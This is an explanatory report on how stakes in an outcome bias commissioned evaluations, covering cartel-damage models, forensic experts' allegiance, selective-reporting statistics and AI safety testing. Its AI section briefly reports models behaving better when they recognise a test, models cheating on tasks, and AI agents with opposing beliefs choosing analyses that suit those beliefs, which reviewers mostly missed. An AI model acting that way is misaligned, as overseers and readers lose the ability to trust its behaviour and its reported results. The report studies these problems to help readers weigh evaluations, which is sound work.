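# How far to trust evaluations commissioned by competing parties: conflicts of interest in court models and AI safety tests

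## What a commissioned evaluation is, and why two honest ones can disagree

A commissioned evaluation is a study, model or test ordered by someone with a stake in its result. For example, drug manufacturers pay for trials of their own drugs, companies pay the auditors who examine their accounts, and the two sides of a lawsuit hire economists, engineers or doctors to analyse the facts. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) models test them for dangerous abilities before release and also bring in outside organisations to do so. Someone who took no part in the work, such as a judge or regulator, then has to decide how much weight to give the result.

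Two competent analysts can start from the same records, make no mistakes, hide nothing and still reach figures that differ by a factor of three. Observers tend to suspect dishonesty when a result suits the party that paid for it, and sometimes they are right, but the result may also be honest. To determine how a stake in the outcome affects a result, we first need to know how much honest results can differ.

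The commissioning party is the person or organisation that orders the evaluation. In a lawsuit, it typically hires a retained expert, a specialist who analyses evidence for one side and testifies about it. The expert often presents model-based evidence, meaning a finding that depends on a statistical, economic, scientific or computer model as well as on observed facts. For example, an invoice for 130 euros is an observed fact, but the claim that the same goods would have cost 120 euros if the sellers had competed is model-based, because nobody ever charged that price. Estimating that price requires design choices, which are decisions about data, comparison, method or scoring that can change the result.

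### A cartel and two estimates

Suppose a buyer accuses a cartel (a group of sellers who fix prices instead of competing) of raising the price of a product. A unit cost 100 euros before the cartel and 130 during it. In a similar market abroad without a cartel, the price rose from 100 to 120 over the same years. The buyer bought one million units at 130 and claims the overcharge, which is the price it paid minus what it would have paid without the cartel.

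The buyer's expert uses a before-and-after model. She assumes that without the cartel the price would have stayed at its old level of 100, so she finds an overcharge of 30 a unit and puts the claim at 30 million euros. The sellers' expert uses a comparison-market model. He assumes the price would have matched the 120 charged abroad, so he finds an overcharge of 10 and puts the claim at 10 million. Both experts used real prices and calculated correctly.

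They differ over a quantity that appears on no invoice. Write *c* for the part of the price rise that the cartel caused, and *m* for the part that would have happened anyway, because of dearer raw materials, say, or stronger demand. The price rose by 30, so

*c* + *m* = 30.

That is one equation with two unknowns. To solve it, the buyer's expert assumes that *m* = 0, meaning that only the cartel moved the price. The sellers' expert assumes that *m* = 20, meaning that without the cartel this market would have moved exactly as the market abroad did. Any other split that adds up to 30 fits the recorded prices equally well.

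| Assumption about the price without the cartel | That price | Overcharge per unit | Claim on one million units |
|---|---|---|---|
| It would have stayed where it was (before-and-after) | 100 | 30 | 30 million |
| It would have risen as it did abroad (comparison market) | 120 | 10 | 10 million |
| Local costs would have pushed it higher than abroad | 125 | 5 | 5 million |
| It would have fallen | 95 | 35 | 35 million |

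The last two rows matter because the truth may lie outside the range between two rival figures, although people who hear both tend to assume it lies within it. The midpoint, an overcharge of 20, has no special standing either, since it is correct only if the price would have risen by 10 without the cartel, which neither expert believes. The CNMC's *Guide for Quantifying Harm from Competition Law Infringements* (2023), which Spain's competition authority wrote for judges and experts, warns against automatically averaging the two sides' figures and recommends looking for the cause of the gap.

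Finding the cause takes more data than the four prices. *Applying Econometrics to Estimate Damages* states the premise of the before-and-after model, which is that the market did not change substantially apart from the illegal conduct. If it did change, the model needs enough data to adjust for the changes. If the sellers' cost records show that raw materials became more expensive during those years, 30 is too high. The comparison-market model needs a market abroad that resembles this one in everything except the cartel, and that the cartel did not affect. The second condition can fail without anyone noticing. The European Commission's *Quantifying Harm in Actions for Damages* (2011), a draft guide for courts and litigants, points out that sellers in a neighbouring market may raise their own prices because the cartel has relieved them of competitive pressure. If that happened here, the cartel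 caused some of the rise from 100 to 120, and 10 is only a minimum.

In this example both markets started at 100, so the sellers' expert can subtract one price from the other. Where the starting prices differ, economists compare the changes, a method called difference-in-differences. In the European Commission's own illustration, the price of flour rises by 40 euros a bag in the cartel's country and by 10 euros elsewhere because cereals became more expensive, which leaves 30 euros attributable to the cartel. The calculation assumes a common trend, meaning that both prices would have moved in step without the cartel. An expert can plot the two prices for the years outside the cartel period, or test them statistically. A long record of parallel movement makes the assumption more believable but does not prove it. Maier-Rigaud and Sudaric (2019), in *The Difference-in-Differences Approach to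 the Estimation of Cartel Damage*, acknowledge that no conclusive test exists, because nobody can observe how prices would have moved without the cartel. Both are economists at the consultancy NERA, and they wrote against the habit of treating difference-in-differences as the better method in general.

Their numerical example also shows that the two methods can agree. During a cartel the price is 8 euros, against 6 in the comparison market; afterwards the prices are 10 and 9. Comparing only the cartel market's own prices would suggest that the cartel made the product cheaper. An expert who knows that production cost 6 euros during the cartel, and that competing sellers earn a margin of 1 euro, can work out a competitive price of 7 and an overcharge of 1. Difference-in-differences gives the same overcharge: a gap of 2 euros during the cartel minus a gap of 1 euro afterwards. The methods sometimes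 agree on real data too. Laitenberger and Smuda (2013), in *Estimating Consumer Damages in Cartel Cases*, applied both to German households' purchases of detergent during a cartel that ran from 2002 to 2005, and their estimates of the average overcharge all fell between 6.7 and 6.9 percent. Such agreement is some evidence that the estimates are right, because each method can go wrong in a way that the other does not.

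No one can check the answer. The European Commission concedes that there is no single true value of the harm, only best estimates that rest on assumptions, and it kept the guide largely unchanged in the final version, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Actions for damages*. *Just Like Rube Goldberg* (Peruzzi, 2023), a study of economic models in American competition cases, finds that courts there also generally cannot test a model's output against events. They ask instead whether the model suits the market in question and whether its data are good enough.

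### Conflict, bias and fraud

So far, each expert has done only what a neutral one might have done. But the buyer's expert chose the method that gave the larger claim, and the sellers' expert chose the one that gave the smaller claim. If experts' choices favor the side that hired them often enough, the stake in the result is probably influencing those choices.

The Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Royal Mail Group Limited v DAF Trucks Limited* (2023) is a British judgment on a real dispute of this type. DAF and four other truck makers had admitted to colluding on prices between 1997 and 2011, and two large customers, Royal Mail and the telecommunications group BT, sued DAF for the overcharge. Both sides' experts built regression models, which estimate how much each of several factors contributes to a price. DAF's expert estimated that there was no overcharge, while the customers' expert estimated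 one of between 6.7 and 14.7 percent, depending on the period and the type of truck. For Royal Mail alone, that came to about £30 million.

Most of that gap came from a few design choices. The experts disagreed about whether to run the models in pounds or euros and at what exchange rate, whether the financial crisis of 2008 to 2010 needed its own adjustment, and whether the extra margin on trucks that met new emissions standards came from the cartel or from buyers' willingness to pay. The exchange-rate question alone accounted for nearly twice as much of the gap as the crisis. The tribunal settled on 5 percent. It called both experts' conclusions "robustly arguable" and, in the same sentence, "clearly influenced in favour of the commercial interests of their respective clients".

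That sentence makes sense only if one keeps three ideas apart. A conflict of interest is a stake or relationship that could influence an evaluator's judgement. The National Academies, which advise the United States government on science and medicine, likewise define it as circumstances that create a risk to professional judgement. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Conflict of interest*, the conflict exists even if nobody is influenced. The University of New Mexico Health Sciences Center tells its staff that a finding of conflict does not imply unethical conduct. One can usually establish a conflict by reading a contract or a list of shareholdings.

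Bias is a systematic shift in the result away from what a disinterested evaluator would have found. It can't be detected from the contract alone. Detecting it takes a comparison, for instance with what neutral analysts make of the same data, or with how the same experts answer when they work for the other side. An expert with a large stake may still give the number that a neutral one would have given, and bias can also arise without any stake, as when an expert leans toward a favourite method. Fraud is deliberate deception, such as inventing data or knowingly misreporting a result. In the truck case, the tribunal described bias on both sides, in work that it thought a competent economist could defend. This combination of bias and defensible work is the hardest to deal with, because a search for lies will not find it.

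### What a test of an AI model consists of

The word "model" has two meanings in this report. An economist's model is a tool for producing an estimate, whereas an AI model is the thing being tested in an AI evaluation. An AI model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of data to write text, produce code or carry out tasks.

Testers typically give the AI model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse how it responds, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). They run the model in a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions during the test. In a test of whether a model can find a security flaw in a program, one harness might only let the model read the program's text and reply, while another lets it run the program, keep notes and try again after a failure. The same model will usually score higher with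 the second harness.

Testers also decide how much effort to put into getting a model to show what it can do or how it tends to behave. This effort, called elicitation, includes rewording the instructions, improving the tools and allowing more attempts. Suppose a model solves a problem on 10 percent of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. A tester who allows one attempt will see success 10 percent of the time, while a tester who allows ten attempts and counts any success will see it about 65 percent of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Both figures are accurate, and which one a reader needs depends on whether the person to worry about would give up after one failure.

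Some evaluations measure capability, meaning whether the model can do something when asked, such as break into a computer network. If it can, the developer may make the model refuse such requests from the general public. Other evaluations test whether the model tends to misbehave, for example by lying or doing things nobody assigned to it. A tester might give it routine bookkeeping and leave confidential files within reach to see whether it opens them.

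In a test of capabilities, a success proves that the model has the capability, but a failure may only mean that the tester did not try hard enough. In a test of tendencies, a clean record covers only the scenarios the tester thought of, and a model that recognises the test may behave better than it otherwise would. NPR reports that Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that evaluators are losing the ability to examine models that do not believe they are being watched.

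An AI score is therefore easier to check than a cartel overcharge, because another tester with the same model, harness and settings can repeat the test, whereas no one can rerun a market without its cartel. But the people who rely on the score want to know how the model will behave once the public has it, and that has to be inferred, as the overcharge does. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the specific settings of the test. He does not dismiss the results, though, and thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that when current models cheat on a task, they are not doing so in pursuit of some long-term goal.

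### Three arrangements

In a lawsuit, each side commissions its own study. In the truck case, for example, the experts had opposing interests, so each had reason to look for the other's mistakes, and a tribunal heard both. But even in court, there often aren't two full models to compare. In most of the cases Peruzzi examined, the defendant's expert attacked the plaintiff's model without offering an alternative.

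A company may also test a rival's product, as when one AI developer runs its own evaluations on a competitor's model. The tester makes the design choices, and the rival, who knows the product better, can only respond afterwards unless the two have agreed on terms. It is not always obvious which result would benefit the tester. For example, weak elicitation in a test of hacking ability makes the rival's model look less capable, which might put off customers, but also safer.

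In the remaining arrangement, a company commissions an outsider to test the company's own product, with or without payment, and can choose the evaluator. NPR reports that in September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary document pledging to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Anthropic had already announced an embedded assessment, in which outsiders from Accenture work inside the company with access much like an employee's. Accenture is a consulting firm that also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to other companies.

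Buck, who works at Redwood Research and writes on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes two things an outside evaluator may do: generate facts or analyse evidence. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, generates facts when it tests models for dangerous capabilities, and analyses evidence when it reviews a risk report that Anthropic has written about its own models. Evaluators make the design choices behind a score only if they generate the facts themselves; otherwise they inherit the developer's choices.

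An evaluator can have a conflict of interest without being paid. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies apart from free use of their products' computing power, but it has disclosed that this benefit and its work on unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

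## How a stake in the outcome changes the result

A party that commissions an evaluation can influence it without asking anyone to lie, by choosing who does the work, shaping the design, or deciding which results to disclose. The evaluator's own judgement can also drift toward that party's side without anybody intending it.

### Choosing the evaluator

In the cartel example, suppose the buyer's lawyers know two respected economists. One has always used before-and-after models, and the other prefers comparison markets. Each would give the same answer whoever hired them. The lawyers can predict from the economists' earlier reports that her estimate will be near 30 million euros and his near 10 million, so they hire her.

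When lawyers hire an economist as an expert witness, the judge sees her qualifications, her method and perhaps her fee. If he looks up her earlier work, he finds that she has always used this method, which is a good sign of her integrity. He does not see whom the lawyers passed over, or how many other economists they phoned for a first impression. So even if he is right to trust her, he may be wrong to treat her figure as typical of what experts would say. An AI developer can be selective in the same way as the lawyers, by choosing an outside evaluator whose tests usually find few problems.

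### Choosing the design

The party that commissions an evaluation often decides much of its design before the evaluator starts, because it sets the question, deadline and budget and supplies most of the data. A company that orders a test of its own AI model might allow one week and a basic harness. Even an impartial evaluator can then be working within limits that favour the client.

This channel is easier for readers to see than the others because a report normally states its data and method. An expert reader can object that a basic harness understates what the model can do. But the reader can't see why the party chose the design, whether it already knew how that choice would affect the result, or what data it kept back. Suppose the sellers in the cartel have sales records from six countries without a cartel. They can give their expert only the records from the country where prices rose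 most, which makes the overcharge look smallest. The expert's report will describe that market accurately, but readers won't be able to tell from it that the sellers kept back the other five countries' records.

### Choosing what to report

Selective reporting means running several analyses or tests and disclosing only some of them. The reader sees one complete and correct analysis but doesn't know how many others were run. We can calculate how much that number matters.

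Take a question of the yes-or-no kind, such as whether a treatment works, and suppose that the true answer is no. A statistical test at level *a* has a probability *a* of finding an effect anyway, which statisticians call a false positive. By convention *a* is often 0.05. One analysis avoids the error with probability 1 − *a*, and *k* independent analyses all avoid it with probability (1 − *a*)^*k*. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore

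1 − (1 − *a*)^*k*.

If a party runs ten independent analyses at the 0.05 level and there is no real effect, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. Many tests count false positives in both directions. With such tests, if only one direction helps the party, the chance of at least one false positive it can use is about 22 percent.

Other disputes are about an amount. Suppose that each honest analysis gives the true value plus an error that follows a bell curve centred on zero, and measure the errors in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread. If a party runs *k* independent analyses and reports the highest, the average error of the reported figure is

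*m*ₖ = ∫ *x* · *k* · φ(*x*) · Φ(*x*)^(*k*−1) d*x*,

where φ(*x*) is the height of the bell curve at *x* and Φ(*x*) is the share of the curve below *x*. The formula says that any one of the *k* analyses lands at *x* while the remaining *k* − 1 fall below it.

| Independent analyses | Chance of at least one false positive at the 0.05 level | Average error of the highest estimate, in standard deviations |
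|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 |
| 5 | 23% | 1.16 |
| 10 | 40% | 1.54 |
| 20 | 64% | 1.87 |

Suppose the true overcharge is 10 euros a unit and honest estimates scatter around it with a standard deviation of 4 euros. A buyer who runs ten analyses and reports the highest will claim, on average, 10 + 1.54 × 4, or about 16.2 euros. Sellers who run ten and report the lowest will report about 3.8 euros. On one million units, the two figures differ by more than 12 million euros, although the average of all twenty analyses would be close to the truth. Even a party with a small budget can bias its estimate this way, since running just two analyses and keeping the higher adds 0.56 standard deviations, while going from ten to twenty adds only 0.33.

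These figures overstate the gain in most real cases, because analyses of the same data are not independent. If the invoices in the sample happen to show unusually high prices, all ten estimates will be too high, and the party can gain by choosing among them only to the extent that they differ. If every pair of analyses has the same correlation *r*, between 0 and 1, the average gain shrinks to √(1 − *r*) × *m*ₖ. With *r* = 0.75, the best of ten gains 0.77 standard deviations instead of 1.54, and with *r* = 1 all ten give the same answer, so there is no gain. As *r* rises toward 1, the chance of a false positive also falls, from 40 percent toward 5 percent.

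Collecting more data doesn't necessarily remove the gain. A larger sample reduces random error, but more invoices from the cartel years will not show what the price would have been without the cartel.

Each of the ten analyses may be honest work that a careful economist would defend. The party could commission them from ten economists who do not know about each other, and each could truthfully swear that she ran one analysis and reported it. The distortion comes from choosing among the results after seeing them. *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018) argues that the separate decisions in an analysis may all be justifiable, but choosing them because they produce the desired result is not. A developer that submits several private versions of an AI model to a public leaderboard and publishes only the best score makes the same kind of choice.

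### How much honest analyses differ

The gain depends on how much honest analyses differ. Silberzahn and colleagues measured this by giving 29 teams, with 61 analysts, the same records of football players and referees and asking whether referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The teams had no client and knew that their work would become public.

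The teams' estimates, expressed as odds ratios, ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, and 1.31 means that the odds of a red card were 31 percent higher for dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. Every team accounted for the number of games played, but they used 21 different combinations of other factors, such as a player's position or height.

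The full range exaggerates how much most of the estimates disagreed. Twenty-six of the 29 lay between 0.89 and 1.48, and the highest had a margin of error so wide that it was almost uninformative. Still, someone who wanted a particular answer could have chosen a competent analysis to support it, since nine found no significant bias and twenty found a significant one.

A careful reader could not have found agreement by selecting the better analyses, either. Teams with more statistical expertise differed among themselves about as much as the rest. Analysts' ratings of each other's methods had almost no relation to the size of the effect those methods produced. The teams' beliefs before they saw the data did not predict their results, so the spread doesn't seem to come from people finding what they expected.

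A larger study found even less agreement. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) asked 161 researchers in 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. To remove any incentive to find a particular answer, the organisers promised co-authorship to everyone who finished, whatever they found. The teams also had to submit their plans before running their models.

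Seventy-one teams produced 1,253 numerical estimates. About a quarter showed a significant negative effect, 16.9 percent a significant positive one, and the rest no significant effect. The teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of their 89 verdicts, supported it in 23, and said in the other 12 that these data could not test it. There were more verdicts than teams because some teams judged two measures of immigration separately. The organisers recorded 107 common decisions about method, along with the researchers' expertise and attitudes, but these explained less than 5 percent of the variation in the estimates.

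Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, argues that the variation in the teams' results is less alarming than it looks. The teams could choose among six policy questions and several measures of immigration, so in his view they tested several hypotheses. Much of the variation was between results from the same team, and most estimates were close to zero. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answer that they wanted to imitate a common situation where researchers have a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it.

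Engzell's points imply that selective reporting is easier in some ways but more limited in another. Variation within one team makes it easier because a party needs only one expert to obtain a range of answers. A vague question also makes it easier because the party can choose the version that suits it. But if nearly all the estimates are close to zero, the party can choose the direction of the effect without being able to make it look large.

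Clear evidence also leaves less room for selection. In *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*, 38 teams analysed the same brain recordings, made with near-infrared light. At least 80 percent of the teams agreed on five of seven hypotheses about the participants as a group. They agreed less on hypotheses with weaker support from earlier research. A commissioning party therefore has most to gain from selection where the evidence is weak, which is also where a court or regulator most needs help.

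### Why repeating the analysis does not reveal selection

A common check on a study is to rerun its code on its data and see whether the reported number comes out. This can catch arithmetic mistakes and invented results, but not selective reporting. If a party tried several methods and reported only a favourable one, rerunning that analysis will give the same result and won't show how many others the party tried.

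Fresh data would be a better check, but only on part of the problem. If the party chose an analysis that favored it by chance, that luck probably won't recur in a new sample, but a convenient assumption in the analysis will push the result the same way again.

A dispute over the immigration study shows that repeating an analysis is not the same as testing it. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reanalysed the teams' results and concluded that researchers who favoured immigration had found more positive effects on support for social policy than those who opposed it. They calculated that five design decisions accounted for about two-thirds of the gap. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced these numbers but found that Borjas and Breznau's coding of the data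 in effect left out four teams whose results contradicted the conclusion. With those teams restored, the link between researchers' views and their findings was no longer statistically significant.

According to *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a blog post about the dispute, Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 models and found a significant link only in Borjas and Breznau's preferred model and two close variants of it. Borjas and Breznau (2026) reject the criticism in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, so it remains unsettled whether political views influenced the teams. The criticism does not show that Borjas and Breznau picked their model for its result, but a check that only reproduced their numbers would have missed the disagreement.

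*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) tracked how AI agents, AI models that carry out tasks on their own, selected which result to report. The researchers gave agents the same data but opposing beliefs on four questions, such as whether coffee is good for health. They told every agent to analyse the data rigorously and none to reach a particular result. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models in ten rounds and then reported one. Agents with opposing beliefs reported different and often opposite conclusions. On one of the questions, about immigration, they did so even after the researchers had shuffled the data to destroy any real relationship.

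Reviewers usually could not tell from the reports that anything was wrong. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86 percent of them, and of the 40 that humans checked, a majority of reviewers passed 31. The reviewers saw only a summary of the chosen analysis, about as detailed as a published article. Each agent's complete run took roughly 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, so expense no longer does much to stop someone from running many analyses and choosing among them.

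Miao and colleagues also report that the agents reproduced 72 percent of the gap between human researchers with opposing views on immigration. That comparison relies on the same disputed gap, so the experiment is better evidence of what reviewers can miss than of how human researchers behave.

To detect selection, a reader needs to know what other analyses would have shown. Miao and colleagues propose estimating how often plausible analyses of the same data would give a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. If few would, the result is unusual, but not necessarily wrong or deliberately selected. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), which describes a similar use of AI agents to test published research, cautions that researchers may have good reasons for an unusual choice even if their article doesn't give them. Only a complete record of the analyses the party ran, or testimony from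 the people who ran them, can show that the party selected the result.

### Drift in the evaluator's judgement

An evaluator can also favour a client without choosing to. When an expert's judgement drifts toward the side that hired them, specialists call it adversarial allegiance. Murrie and colleagues found this drift in an experiment in which forensic experts believed they were working for one side.

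Neal and Grisso (2014), in *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Bias in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, describe how an expert could come to favour the side that hired them. A defence lawyer may tell the expert over the telephone that a client is really ill and that the system is treating him unfairly, while a prosecutor may say the same man is faking. The expert's first guess then depends on which lawyer called, and the expert tends to look for evidence that supports it. If the lawyer asks which way the expert is leaning before the work is complete, answering makes it harder for the expert to change their mind later. Most of the research behind this account comes from general studies of human judgement, and Neal and Grisso acknowledge that it may not all apply to forensic work.

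The court sees a report whose conclusion follows from the evidence it cites, but it usually doesn't know about the telephone call, the early opinion or the order in which the documents arrived. The expert may not notice the influence of these things, and so may sincerely but mistakenly say under oath that the client did not affect the conclusion.

Drift often consists of checking unwelcome results more carefully than welcome ones. In Miao and colleagues' experiment, two agents saw nearly the same negative association between immigration and support for social policy. The agent with anti-immigration beliefs took it as evidence, while the one with pro-immigration beliefs suspected that differences between countries had caused it and adjusted for them. A good analyst might do either. Agents with opposing beliefs produced almost identical results in the first round, and the gap grew as they reacted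 to what they found.

Suppose an evaluator with this habit accepts her first estimate if it errs in the client's favour, and otherwise redoes the analysis once, independently, and accepts the new result. On average, her estimate will be about 0.40 standard deviations too favourable to the client. If the second analysis has a correlation *r* with the first, the average error is 0.40 × (1 − *r*). This happens even though she never compares the two results to pick the more favourable one, and she can honestly describe the second analysis as extra care.

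The strength of such drift without any instruction to help one side is less certain. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran nearly 5,000 analyses with AI agents on three datasets, including the red-card records. Telling an agent that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made only a modest difference to its conclusion, while encouraging it to search for support made a large difference. Agents most strongly encouraged to search were 34 to 66 percentage points more likely to find the hypothesis supported than agents told that it was implausible. Beliefs mattered more in Miao and colleagues' experiment, possibly because their agents had ten rounds in which to react to their own results. Neither experiment involved a client or a fee, and AI agents may respond to both differently from people.

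Money gives people a reason to favor a particular result, and how they are paid affects how strong that reason is. Suppose the buyer's expert in the cartel case received 1 percent of the damages. Raising her estimate from 10 to 30 million euros would earn her up to 200,000 euros more. With a flat fee of 50,000 euros, she earns the same whatever she finds, but she may hope that satisfied lawyers will hire her again. If a pleasing report raises the chance of one more such job by 20 percentage points, it is worth 10,000 euros to her. This incentive is much weaker in a single case, but it is present in every case she takes.

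If the parties disclose an expert's contract, a reader can see whether her pay depends on the result. The contract won't show whether she hopes for repeat business, so an expert paid a flat fee can seem to have no financial interest in the answer. To judge whether she depends on one kind of client, a reader would have to know whom she has worked for over several years. METR has a similar interest in staying on good terms with AI companies.

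Repeat business can also change the results without changing any expert's mind. If clients rehire the experts whose findings they liked, those experts will gradually do more of the work. Reputation limits this to some extent. Neal and Grisso think that colleagues and lawyers usually recognise experts who deliberately slant their reports, and that these experts come to be seen as "hired guns" and lose credibility. But this depends on others noticing the slant, which is less likely when the expert believes the report.

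## How large the effect is where it has been measured

In a real dispute, the results usually reflect both a party's choices of evaluator, design and results and drift in the evaluator's judgement, so we can't tell from a gap between two sides' results what caused it. To measure drift alone, a researcher has to stop the parties from choosing their evaluators. The psychologists Daniel Murrie and Marcus Boccaccini, with two colleagues, did this in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013) by setting up a false legal consultation.

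### An experiment with a false client

About twenty American states at the time allowed a court to send a sex offender to a mental hospital after his prison sentence if the court thought he was likely to offend again. These courts routinely relied on psychologists and psychiatrists who scored the offender with standard instruments, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*. The two sides' experts had usually read much the same material and were often the only witnesses.

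Murrie's team offered such experts free training in two of the instruments in return for coming back a few weeks later to score case files for what they believed was a state agency. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, a magazine report that draws on interviews with the researchers, says that 118 people from 15 states signed up and 108 came back.

Each expert then spent 15 minutes with a lawyer, who told half of them that he worked for the defence and the other half that he worked for the prosecution. He remarked to the first group that "not every sex offender really poses a high risk of reoffending". He told the second group that the offenders his office brought to trial were more dangerous than most. He hinted to both groups that more paid work might follow. The experts received $400 each for scoring up to four files, and all of them had the same files. Four experts guessed that the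 consultation was fake, and the researchers discarded their scores.

The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) leaves more room for judgement than the Static-99R. An evaluator using the PCL-R has to decide, for example, whether an offender is glib or superficially charming, while the Static-99R relies more on recorded facts, such as the offender's age. The PCL-R has a maximum of 40 points, and a score of 30 is the conventional threshold for psychopathy. The Static-99R has a maximum of 12 points.

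On three of the four files, experts who thought they worked for the prosecution scored the offender about three points higher on the PCL-R than experts who thought they worked for the defence. The fourth file described a man with very few psychopathic traits. The researchers included it to test whether the gap would be smaller when scores were near the bottom of the scale, and to some extent it was.

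Psychologists usually express such a gap as an effect size, *d*, which is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of scores within the groups. If the scores follow a bell curve, the probability that a randomly chosen prosecution expert scores the offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert is Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ is the share of the bell curve below a given point. With no allegiance, this probability would be 50 percent. *An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness* (Short, 2024) gives the effect sizes for both instruments.

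| Instrument | Effect size *d* | Chance that the prosecution's expert scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| PCL-R, three files with a clear gap | 0.55 to 0.85 | 65% to 73% |
| Static-99R | 0.14 to 0.42 | 54% to 62% |

The evidence for the Static-99R is weaker. A forensic psychologist's post about the experiment, on a blog page headed *Evaluating juveniles* (2013), reports a statistically significant difference on one of four files, while Short reports none.

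Murrie and Boccaccini also paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as a court might hear them. In 29 percent of the pairs, the prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points higher on the PCL-R. Boccaccini told Pacific Standard that normal variation should produce such a gap in fewer than 3 percent of pairs.

That comparison overstates the effect of allegiance. The three percent comes from the instrument's published margin of error, which assumes that evaluators agree much more closely than these did. In one case the prosecution's experts gave scores from about 12 to 35, and the defence's experts from about 17 to 34. An average gap of three points and an effect size of 0.7 imply a standard deviation of about 4.3 points within each side. With that much disagreement, about 16 percent of pairs of opposing experts would differ by more than six points in the prosecution's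 favour even without any allegiance. Adding the three-point shift raises the figure to about 31 percent, close to what the researchers found. So allegiance roughly doubled the number of large gaps in the prosecution's favour, and ordinary disagreement between experts accounts for the rest.

### What random assignment rules out

Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, call a lawyer's choice of a like-minded expert a selection effect and explain that only a true experiment can separate it from allegiance. In their experiment, they assigned experts to sides at random. Experts who tended to give high scores were equally likely to land on either side, so any difference beyond luck had to come from something that happened after the assignment. They also compared the two groups' attitudes to the commitment laws and found no difference.

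The design also excluded other ways a side could influence its score. A real expert may interview the offender or ask for different documents, but here everyone worked from identical files, which included an interview transcript. The lawyer also could not commission ten scores and submit the best one. The measured effect therefore reflects drift in the evaluator's judgement.

The experiment doesn't show what caused the drift, because in the same 15 minutes the experts heard one side's arguments, may have felt that they had joined a team, and had some reason to hope for more work. To find out how much was due to money, researchers would have to vary the pay or the prospect of more work while keeping the lawyer's remarks the same.

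Experience, specialty and attitudes toward sex offenders did not predict which experts would show allegiance, and the result did not come from a few grossly biased people. When the researchers asked participants who was most at risk, public employees named private practitioners, and older experts named younger ones. An expert's confidence in her own objectivity is therefore poor evidence that she is objective.

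Even an instrument that relies on recorded facts leaves some choices to the evaluator. The blog gives the example of an 80-year-old man who committed two rapes at 18, was released at 30 and later served several terms for bank robbery. The developers of the Static-99R have given contradictory advice on whether to enter his current age or his age when he last left prison for a sex offence, so evaluators can cite them for either choice. If the evaluator enters 80, the man scores 1 point, and his estimated risk of committing another sex offence is about 3.8 percent. If she enters 30, he scores 5 points and the risk is 11.4 percent.

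### Real cases

The gap is wider in court, where lawyers do choose their experts. Murrie and colleagues had earlier collected PCL-R scores from 23 Texas cases in which both sides' experts assessed the same offender. The prosecution's experts gave an average of about 24 points and the defence's about 18, according to Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training for Field Reliability Challenges*. Short gives the effect size as 1.03, which by the same formula as before means the prosecution's expert would give the higher score about 77 percent of the time.

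The three-point gap in the experiment doesn't show that half of the six-point gap in court is drift and the other half is lawyers' choice of expert. Real experts may work with a lawyer for months instead of 15 minutes, and they gather some of their own evidence, so drift may be stronger in court. But they also expect cross-examination, which may restrain them. The offenders were also different people, and some are harder to score than others.

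Evaluators also agree less on PCL-R scores in court than in research. Researchers measure agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when two evaluators give each person nearly the same score and close to 0 when their scores are unrelated. For the PCL-R, it is between 0.86 and 0.94 in research settings, but it was 0.39 between opposing experts in the Texas cases. *Rater (dis)agreement on risk assessment measures in sexually violent predator proceedings* (Meeks, Turner and colleagues, 2009) reports 0.42 for the PCL-R, 0.48 for another instrument that predicts sexual offending, and 0.64 for the Static-99, the earlier version of the Static-99R. The differences in scores often favoured the side that had hired the expert, though this was less apparent with the Static-99.

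Evaluators can disagree without any allegiance to the side that hired them, because some score everyone higher than others do. In a study of 558 Texas offenders that Palo Alto University describes, differences between evaluators accounted for about 32 percent of the variation in PCL-R scores. A lawyer who knows which evaluators score high can therefore get a high score by hiring one of them, even if that evaluator's scoring doesn't shift toward the lawyer's side.

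Some experts also choose which side to work for. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 forensic psychologists in places with the death penalty whether they would evaluate a defendant who might face it. Eighteen would work for the defence, or for the defence and the court, but not for the prosecution. Nobody would refuse only the defence. Another 42 would take no such case, and 140 would accept work from anyone. On a nine-point scale of support for the death penalty, the eighteen averaged 2.04, compared with 3.33 for those who would work for anyone.

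Neal's survey shows that experts' beliefs can affect which side they agree to work for, before any lawyer has tried to influence them. It doesn't measure how those beliefs affect their findings. More than two-thirds said they would accept work from either side, so refusals alone are unlikely to explain most of the gap between opposing experts. The survey covers only what psychologists said they would do, in an area where many people have strong moral views.

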